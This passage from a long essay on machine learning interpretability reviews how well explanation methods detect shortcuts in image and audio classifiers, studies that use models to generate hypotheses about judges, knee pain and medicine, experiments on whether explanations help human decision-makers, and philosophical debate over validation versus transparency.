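All the methods highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but most highlight it almost as strongly when the network ignores it, and the input gradient highlights it more strongly. A user who looked only at the first column would therefore wrongly conclude that the methods work. The difference between the two networks' maps was larger for the hand X-rays, where the flawed network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the sound network's 0.46 to 0.61. No method dealt reliably with the blur.

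Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers entered them as concepts. When they entered only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for the flawed and sound networks were too similar to tell apart.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. They warned some of them about possible planted signals. These are the median ratings for the flawed network:

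| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the network. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective for people who didn't know what to look for. That is a little harsh, because the explanations did make people more doubtful. The median rating fell from 4 to 3 with every kind of explanation, although a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using a flawed network.

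*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some of these methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers judge a method partly by whether its explanations differ between flawed and sound networks. This is reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, but an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model to use for comparison.

### Newer methods

The best recent results come from methods that collect many explanations and name what they have in common. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests such a method on sound recordings with five planted correlations, four of which the networks learned as shortcuts. The method correctly described three of the four and raised no false alarms about networks without a shortcut. The fourth was wind, which the method described only as "a continuous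 sound". These results are encouraging, but four shortcuts is a very small sample.

False alarms remain a problem for many older methods. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a microscope lens or a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions at controlled rates. Several concept-based methods, including relatives of TCAV, flagged artefacts that the network had never learned to use, while the new method, ICON, gave them almost no weight. ICON's list of concepts included nine artefacts that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues had found few false alarms with TCAV, so its reliability may depend on the images and on how researchers score it. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a similar problem with heat maps. In experiments with watermarks and lightness, the explanations depended more on how much a feature stood out in the image than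 on how useful it was for the task.

Other tests check whether an explanation tracks the strength of a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0 and 100 percent of the training images and trained a separate network at each rate. It measured each network's reliance on the block by how much accuracy changed when the block was absent. The output of its explanation method correlated with this measure at 0.85 for photographs of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. This is good evidence that the method responds to real reliance, but a correlation across many networks doesn't show whether an auditor would notice a weak shortcut in the one network she has.

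Some methods also fail where others succeed. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests a concept-based method on simple drawings in which the outcome depends on a known feature, such as whether a shape is a square or a circle. The method had trouble when the outcome depended on the shape's position, which heat maps show well. Auditors should therefore use both when possible.

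### What the person reading the explanation has to know

As with the asthma rule, an explanation can show what a prediction depends on, but a person has to judge whether it should. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students took part in six sessions, where they looked at the concepts that image classifiers used and marked the ones they considered spurious, so that the researchers could remove them. Most people can tell that a bird classifier shouldn't rely on water in the background, but far fewer could judge whether a model should rely on a blood test.

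The person also has to see the right cases. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a heat map can confirm a suspected shortcut only if the image contains the signal and the user asks about the class that goes with it. An engineer who checks a knee network on images without hospital tags will never see a highlighted tag, however heavily the network relies on tags when they are present. If a shortcut is visible in 5 percent of a network's explanations, somebody who looks at 20 of them at random has a 36 percent chance of missing it. For somebody who looks at 100, the chance is less than 1 percent. Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the Allen School that a network might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many.

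Experts need a long time to review hundreds of heat maps, according to *RoentMod* (2025). *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) offers a faster method, which divides each image into named parts, such as "sky" or "road", and adds up how much each part contributed to the model's predictions across the whole collection. This can reveal shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of images, if the software has a name for the relevant part.

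It matters whether a feature has a name, because people can only judge what they can identify. A hospital tag sits in one corner of the image, and anybody can see that it has nothing to do with arthritis. Blur isn't confined to one spot, and a patient's sex shows up across the whole X-ray in differences that even a radiologist might not be able to point to. A loan model may combine forty facts into a quantity that no loan officer has a word for. In such cases, an explanation can be faithful to the model and still show the reader nothing they can recognize as a flaw.

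Even naming the feature that an explanation highlights may not be enough to reveal a flaw. If the highlight is over a chest tube, a radiologist knows that the tube is there because someone has already found the collapsed lung. An engineer who doesn't know this could take the highlight as a sign that the network works, because it is in the right part of the chest.

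## Can a model's rules teach people something new about the problem?

A radiologist can recognise a chest tube as a shortcut, but a model may also depend on something no expert has an opinion about. That could be another shortcut or a real fact about the disease or the court that people have missed. The explanation looks the same either way, so other evidence is needed to tell which it is.

Going from "the model uses this" to "this is so" involves three separate claims, and the asthma pattern shows how easily they come apart:

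| Claim | How to check it | Asthma in the pneumonia records |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions depend on the feature | Read the model, or change the feature in a record and run the model again | True: the additive model gives asthma patients a lower risk |
| The feature goes with the outcome | Measure both in cases that played no part in training | True: asthma patients died less often |
| The feature brings about the outcome | Run an experiment, or find a comparison that comes close to one | False: intensive care kept them alive |

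### Judges and defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) put a pattern through most of these checks in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. The label was the judge's decision, not anything the defendant did later. Doctors' decisions had distorted the label in the pneumonia records, but this study was about the judges' decisions themselves.

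The researchers trained a neural network on mug shots from 22,696 arrests and reported its results on another 9,604. They set aside 19,009 more until a journal had accepted the article. A model that combined the face with age, gender, criminal record and current charge had an AUC of 0.780, and the network that used only the face had 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounted for (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or about 45 percent, of the predictive signal. On another measure of fit, it accounted for 27 percent. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

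Race, skin tone, age, gender, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and people's own guesses about whom the judge would detain together explained only 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. The researchers needed people to name what else the network was using. Two real photographs differ in many irrelevant ways, so the researchers generated synthetic faces and gradually altered each one to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13 percent for one version of a face and 41 percent for the other.

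Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people interpret the pairs, because researchers can read their own ideas into such images. They showed 54 people 50 pairs each, paid them for guessing which face had the higher prediction, and told them the right answer each time. The guesses were barely better than chance at first but 67 percent correct after 30 pairs, compared with only 51.4 percent after practice with pairs of real mug shots. Nearly 40 percent of the participants then described the same difference, how well-groomed the person looked. The researchers had already tested the method on age, where they knew the answer, and about 82 percent of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

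To find a second feature, they trained a new network on pairs of defendants with similar grooming, one detained and one released. About 22 percent of the comments on the new faces described how full or heavy they were.

A feature that tracks the network's predictions might be related only to the network's mistakes, and not to judges' decisions. To check, the researchers had another 343 people rate real mug shots for each feature, then compared the ratings with judges' decisions. Judges detained 23.3 percent of defendants overall. The detention rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for defendants rated one standard deviation better groomed, and 2.8 points lower for those rated one standard deviation fuller-faced. When the researchers adjusted for the known influences and for the other feature, the difference for fullness hardly changed, but the one for grooming fell by about half and became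 only borderline statistically significant. The main findings held up in the arrests that the researchers had set aside.

The patterns also seem to be new to people who work in the courts. When asked how judges decide, none of fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one something like a heavy face.

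Judges might still be using the face as a sign of real risk. For that to be the whole explanation, the face-based prediction would have to be nearly twice as strongly related to rearrest as it was among released defendants. Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have been rearrested, so Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude only tentatively that judges are making a mistake.

It is also unclear whether appearance itself affects the decision. The patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for how poor or mentally unwell the defendants looked. In an online experiment, they assigned criminal records and altered faces at random, and participants recommended detention more often for the less groomed and thinner faces. But the participants weren't judges, and the researchers say only a field experiment could settle the question, perhaps by changing how well-groomed defendants are before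 the hearing. The study found two new patterns in judges' decisions but hasn't established what causes them. Most of what the network uses is also still unidentified, since the new features and the known influences together explain just 27 percent of the variation in its predictions.

### Knee pain that X-ray grades don't explain

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade from radiologists. The cause could lie outside the knee, or the standard grades could miss some of the painful damage. Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility by training a neural network to predict each patient's self-reported pain score from the X-ray. A network trained to copy radiologists' grades would have learned to miss any damage the grades miss.

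They used a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, they trained the network on 2,877 people and checked it on 1,295 others. To measure how much of the gap in pain remained, they fitted

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where b is the difference between the groups at the same severity. If a new measure of severity captures more of what hurts, b gets closer to zero. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The improvement depended on having patients of different races and incomes in the training data.

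This is good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grades miss, but a smaller b doesn't prove that the information is about the knee. Networks can recognise a patient's sex or hospital from an X-ray, and one that recognised race could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage. Comparing patients of the same race, or the two knees of one patient, would test this, because recognising race wouldn't help a network predict which patient or knee hurts more. Ludwig and Mullainathan add that the study couldn't isolate the defects. So a surgeon has a better prediction of pain but doesn't know which defect to look for.

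### Jumps in risk at round numbers

In *Death by Round Numbers*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022) fitted readable additive models to four medical datasets, so they knew exactly which features the models used. They looked for sudden changes in the risk of death and found some at round-number values of medical measurements. They concluded that these jumps reflect treatment habits, since a doctor may well start treatment when a blood test reaches 5.0, but nothing in the body changes abruptly between 4.9 and 5.0. They also found that patients with moderately raised creatinine had a higher risk than patients with severely raised creatinine, and estimated that this pattern represents about 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States.

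That estimate is only as good as the assumption that treatment explains the pattern. To check it, researchers can see whether treatment jumps at the same value as the death rate. Suppose that 14 percent of patients just below a threshold die and 11 percent just above it, while the share who receive a treatment rises from 30 to 60 percent. If nothing else changes at the threshold, the effect of the treatment on the additional patients who get it is

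(14 − 11) / (60 − 30) = 0.10

or ten deaths prevented for every 100 of them. Patients just above and just below the threshold are otherwise much alike, which makes this almost as informative as an experiment. If the treatment rate doesn't change at that value, the researchers need another explanation.

The jumps probably have the same kind of cause as the asthma rule, but a hospital can use them to find patients whom doctors may be treating too late.

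### Chess concepts and a missing protein motif

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from weaker ones, and kept the patterns that another network could learn and that didn't already appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

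Chess avoids one of the problems in the other studies because AlphaZero was trained on the actual game, so its data don't misrepresent chess. Players can also test an unfamiliar plan by playing it out. It was still uncertain whether people could learn the concepts. The result is encouraging, but the study tested only four players and compared them with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

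A modest example from biology was confirmed more clearly. ESM-2 is a neural network that learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) used a second network to separate ESM-2's activity into features, one of which responded to the Nudix box, a short sequence found in a family of enzymes. The feature also responded strongly to a protein whose entry in the Swiss-Prot database didn't list a Nudix box. Another database, InterPro, did list one, which confirms that the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete, although other researchers had evidently already recorded the Nudix box. Finding out what the protein does in a cell would take laboratory work.

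### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is usually a lack of scientific evidence connecting the two, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty. She considers not understanding the model itself a lesser obstacle, though scientists often assume that it prevents them from understanding the phenomenon.

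She starts with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences without any discrimination by institutions, but studying the coins more closely wouldn't establish whether real cities became segregated this way. For that, researchers had to investigate why people move, and twenty years later they found limited evidence that such preferences matter.

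Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why some moles need a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. That suggests its predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks researchers can use it to form hypotheses about disease, but not yet to explain why people become ill.

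The third network predicts from dating-site photographs whether people describe themselves as gay or straight. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain why this network is so much less informative than the other two, since all three are equally opaque.

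Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, object that her claim depends on what counts as understanding. They think it is tenable but weak if a rough grasp of a phenomenon is enough. But if understanding means being able to explain the phenomenon, they argue that scientists' poor understanding of neural networks does limit what they can learn from the networks.

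The knee study supports the objection. Researchers can't test whether a particular defect causes pain until somebody identifies the defect, and the network's opacity prevents that. In the court study, researchers could design an experiment on grooming only because people had first named it. The skin cancer example has the same weakness, because the medical evidence connects the appearance of moles with cancer but doesn't show that this network relies on the mole rather than something else in the photograph. Sullivan partly allows for this. She accepts that a completely opaque model explains nothing and that heat maps can expose a network that relies on an obvious proxy.

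Reading a model can't replace evidence about the world. Schelling's model of segregation was completely transparent, but people still had to study real neighbourhoods. However, researchers usually have to read at least part of a learned model to know what evidence to look for.

### What multiplicity does to a hypothesis

Even a correct reading of a model's rules describes only that model, and another equally accurate model may use different features. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that when two inputs are closely correlated, small chance variations in the training data can determine which one gets the weight, with little effect on the predictions.

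Suppose judges detain 20 percent of defendants with tidy hair and 30 percent of the others, and ignore whether their shirts are clean. In a sample of 2,000 defendants, 1,900 have both features or neither, 50 have only tidy hair and 50 have only a clean shirt. Only the last 100 can show which feature matters. On average, judges will detain 10 of the 50 with only tidy hair and 15 of the 50 with only a clean shirt. But in about one such sample in ten, judges will happen to detain more of the tidy-haired group, and a model that uses shirts will fit better than one that uses hair. A researcher who interprets that model correctly will then form the wrong hypothesis about the judges.

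One remedy is to train many models that are about equally accurate and check whether all of them need the feature. If a model that doesn't use hair does just as well, the researcher should say only that hair or shirts may matter, without claiming which. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all learn from the same records, as the pneumonia models did when they picked up the asthma pattern.

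New data help with a different problem, patterns that arise by chance. A researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent level will find about 50 that appear to matter, but only two or three will pass the test again in a fresh sample. More data would also help with the hair and shirts, because with 20,000 defendants the order would be reversed in fewer than one sample in a thousand. But new cases from the same hospitals or courts are likely to share any hidden cause, as the pneumonia test set did, so records from places with different practices are more useful.

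An experiment would deal with both problems. If researchers assigned tidy hair and clean shirts independently at random, about 1,000 of 2,000 defendants would have one without the other, compared with 100 in the ordinary records. The experiment would be about as informative as ordinary records on 20,000 people. Unlike a larger set of court records, random assignment would also break any connection between grooming and other influences on the judge, such as a defendant's poverty.

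## Do explanations help the people who make the decisions?

The researchers who studied judges' reactions to mug shots could examine one model at length, but a doctor, judge or loan officer often has a few minutes to decide a single case, with a recommendation on the screen and perhaps some reasons beside it. Many developers and regulators expect people who see the reasons to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have tested this in experiments, because even a perfectly faithful explanation might not have this effect.

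American medical regulation depends partly on the same expectation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives clinicians recommendations isn't regulated this way if it meets four criteria. One is that the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however good its explanations are.

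The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by describing in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. Much of this concerns the learning procedure and the model's performance, not the model's rules. But the agency adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient helps clinicians. It says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

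### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that almost anyone could read, a weighted sum of either two facts about the apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some of them saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same in all these groups except for one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

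In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

The final apartment tested whether people would correct a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

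In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The two-fact model with visible weights and the eight-fact model without them had about the same influence. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

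In the last experiment, some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than participants without the message, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference for them. Without the message, people who saw the weights again did worse.

The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee, and professionals might behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a person can understand a rule well enough to predict its output but not notice when the rule makes a serious mistake.

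### When the person and the model are about equally accurate

Several earlier experiments had found that people decide better with explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the model alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people defer to this model would have improved their results, whether or not they understood it.

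Suppose a model is right with probability p. An explanation raises people's accuracy by g points when the advice is right and lowers it by h points when the advice is wrong. Then

overall change = p × g − (1 − p) × h

If advice is right 87% of the time, an explanation that raises people's accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 20 points when the advice is wrong still raises overall accuracy by about 1.8 points. So an average improvement doesn't show that people have become better at rejecting bad advice. Some studies can't test whether they have. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only correct advice, which the paper lists as a limitation.

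Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Online workers, about 100 in each group, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When LIME also highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, they were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

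For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes. Replacing LIME's highlights with passages chosen by a person made no significant difference, so poor explanations weren't the whole problem. When people were shown the evidence for the opposite answer in cases where the model's confidence was low, they agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

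### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, their accuracy was 73.0 percent. They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a systematically biased one in another three. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of images.

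| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model's explanations gave clinicians the information they needed to distrust it. The explanations highlighted irrelevant findings, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped modestly but didn't undo the harm.

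Studies of specialists who used ordinary models have found small gains from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations too. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not significant.

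*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

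Evidence from real clinical work is scarcer. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of diagnostic models, and none of them tested whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions.

### Overload, persuasion and the cost of checking

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartments. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Participants in those experiments guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who understood the model would have guessed a high price for the odd apartment. The fourth experiment left out this step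 and people who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The red message removed the difference, as one would expect if people had overlooked the extra bathrooms.

Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. For the law questions, Bansal and colleagues took the explanation of each correct answer from a preparation book and wrote a plausible argument for every wrong one, so the model's answer came with a supporting argument whether it was right or wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" to describe how persuasive explanations can create unwarranted trust, even in incorrect advice.

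A third reason is that checking takes effort. It is worth a person's while only if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

In the beer experiment, someone who accepted every recommendation would have judged 42 of the 50 reviews correctly. Each correct answer paid five cents, so correcting the other eight would have earned at most 40 cents more. That would have meant reading all 50 reviews, which takes about 14 minutes at 17 seconds each. To encourage people to try, the researchers added a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90 percent, or a dollar for accuracy above 95 percent.

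A clinician has much stronger reasons to avoid mistakes but may have other patients waiting. The more accurate the model is, the less likely any single check is to catch an error, and each check takes longer when the explanation is long.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

One reply to these results is that explanations help when they let people verify an answer more easily than they could work it out themselves. The FDA guidance mentions software that warns clinicians not to give certain beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, to a patient with asthma. A clinician can check the patient's record for asthma and look up the warning for the drug. If either is missing, the advice has no basis. A heat map over a lung shows where the network found its evidence, but the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray to check the answer.

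Some evidence fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task, people who had explanations had a median error rate about one fifth that of people who had only the predictions. When an explanation marks a suspected defect, an inspector can look at that spot, which may be why the gain was so large. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In cases that both they and the model had got wrong, seeing the explanation for the model's answer moved them towards the right one, presumably because they could see that the reasons were bad. A more direct test would give people the same advice with explanations that are easier or harder to check.

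People may also learn over many cases when to trust a model, if they are told the right answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with a model to the better of the two working alone. The differences are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the combination did worse. When people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the difference was −0.31. When they received both, it was 0.30, though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

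A lack of feedback could explain part of the disappointing record, since only 10 of the 74 studies gave any. But none of them varied feedback within the experiment, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case. People working with the model did better than either the model or people alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

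In many high-stakes decisions, the person deciding never gets this feedback. A judge who detains a defendant doesn't find out whether the defendant would have been rearrested, and a lender doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Doctors do get it when a later test settles the diagnosis.

### Reading a model before anyone uses it

These experiments tested people who had to decide one case at a time. An engineer or auditor who studies a model before anyone uses it has a different task, with more time, many cases to compare and no patient who needs a decision. Explanations that didn't help people decide single cases could still help with this task.

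In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design apartments that the model would misprice because they had read its weights and seen how much it added for each bathroom. They write that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Yet the same weights seem to have distracted the participants who saw them.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that used a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A nurse reading one patient's prediction might find this reasonable, and the prediction would often be correct. Someone deciding whether to install the model in another hospital would need to know whether priests there visit at the same stage of illness.

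In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, each clinician saw at most three predictions from the biased model. An auditor who compared the model's explanations for hundreds of older and younger patients would have had a far better chance of noticing the bias. The auditor could still have missed it, because heat maps can look much the same for flawed and sound networks.

What an auditor learns can also help the person who decides the case. In the fourth apartment experiment, the researchers already knew which kind of apartment the model would misprice, and they used the red message to alert participants to those apartments. Similarly, a hospital that knew its model was unreliable for patients over 80 could withhold the model's predictions for them, so clinicians wouldn't have to work out what the highlighted bones meant.

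## Is proven performance enough without knowing the rules?

A hospital can discover that its model is unreliable for patients over 80 by comparing the model's predictions for those patients with their later diagnoses. It doesn't need explanations of the predictions to do this. Some philosophers think people should use this kind of check, which developers call validation, to decide whether to rely on a model, and that nobody needs to know the model's rules.

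### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019, by comparing opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. His argument has three premises:

1. Where people know little about causes, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should.
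2. In medicine, people often know little about causes.
3. Using a less accurate model means missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

He concludes that doctors should use whichever model has proved most accurate at the task in hand, even if nobody can explain its predictions.

Medical history supports the first premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of two vitamin compounds to people at risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. Both treatments had seemed reasonable, so a doctor who finds a model's rule plausible doesn't yet have good evidence that the model works.

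London adds that doctors often can't say how they reach their own judgements, so an opaque model is less novel than it seems. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that doctors also tend to overrate those judgements compared with statistical methods.

He reads the asthma case differently from the researchers who rejected the neural network. In his view, a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was right about who dies under the usual treatment, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. He wants regulators to approve each model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Before doctors use a model, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients.

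That is a good diagnosis, but a trial can harm patients before it reveals such a fault. In the invented pneumonia example, 5 percent of asthma patients died in intensive care and 20 percent would have died at home. Suppose a trial includes 200 of them, and doctors follow the model for half and send them home. About 20 of those patients would die, compared with 5 in the other group. The trial would reveal the fault after about 15 additional deaths, whereas the Pittsburgh team found it by reading a rule.

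### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a similar conclusion on a theory of knowledge called reliabilism:

1. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. People can establish that a model is such a process without following its calculations.
3. So a doctor can be justified in believing the results of an opaque model.

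They list four kinds of evidence for the second premise. Developers can compare the model's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether the results hold when its assumptions change, look at its record in use, and ask experts to assess it. This evidence is meant to rule out luck, since a process that has been right only by chance is less likely to be right next time than a reliable one.

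Durán and Jongsma argue that explanations can't do this job, because a doctor who relies on a heat map must first know that it describes the model correctly, and the method that drew it is opaque too. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a rule list, because the doctor reads the model itself. In Catalonia, restricting the model to a readable form hardly reduced accuracy, although Durán and Jongsma suspect that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of using AI.

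They claim less than their title might suggest. They accept that understanding how a model works can add to the evidence that it is reliable, and that a system such as IBM's Watson for Oncology can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They also say that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Two doctors may both believe a model's warning that a premature baby is likely to develop an infection. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Knowing the model's rules wouldn't settle that disagreement either. They report in *Response to our reviewers* that critics' main worries included whether reliabilism can replace transparency.

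Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar position by distinguishing explanation from justification. An explanation has to give the reasons that produced a decision, while a justification only has to give good reasons for it. They think people can trust a model that others can justify, even if nobody can explain it.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as well-founded predictions or decisions that don't discriminate, and that they can often achieve these aims without interpreting the model. She concludes that they should discuss the aims directly, because treating opacity as the problem makes them overlook other solutions.

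Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost-based hospital risk score is a strong example in her favour, because they measured the score's racial bias without needing the model's rules. But they already knew which groups to compare. The Pittsburgh team wanted to find dangerous patterns that nobody had thought of, and for that it is harder to name a good substitute for reading the rules.

### The robot surgeon

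The simplest case for relying on performance comes from a thought experiment in which an audience at a machine learning conference imagined needing an operation for cancer. They could choose a human surgeon who could answer any question about the operation but had a 15 percent chance of killing the patient, or a robot that had a 2 percent chance of failure but couldn't explain anything. Almost everyone chose the robot.

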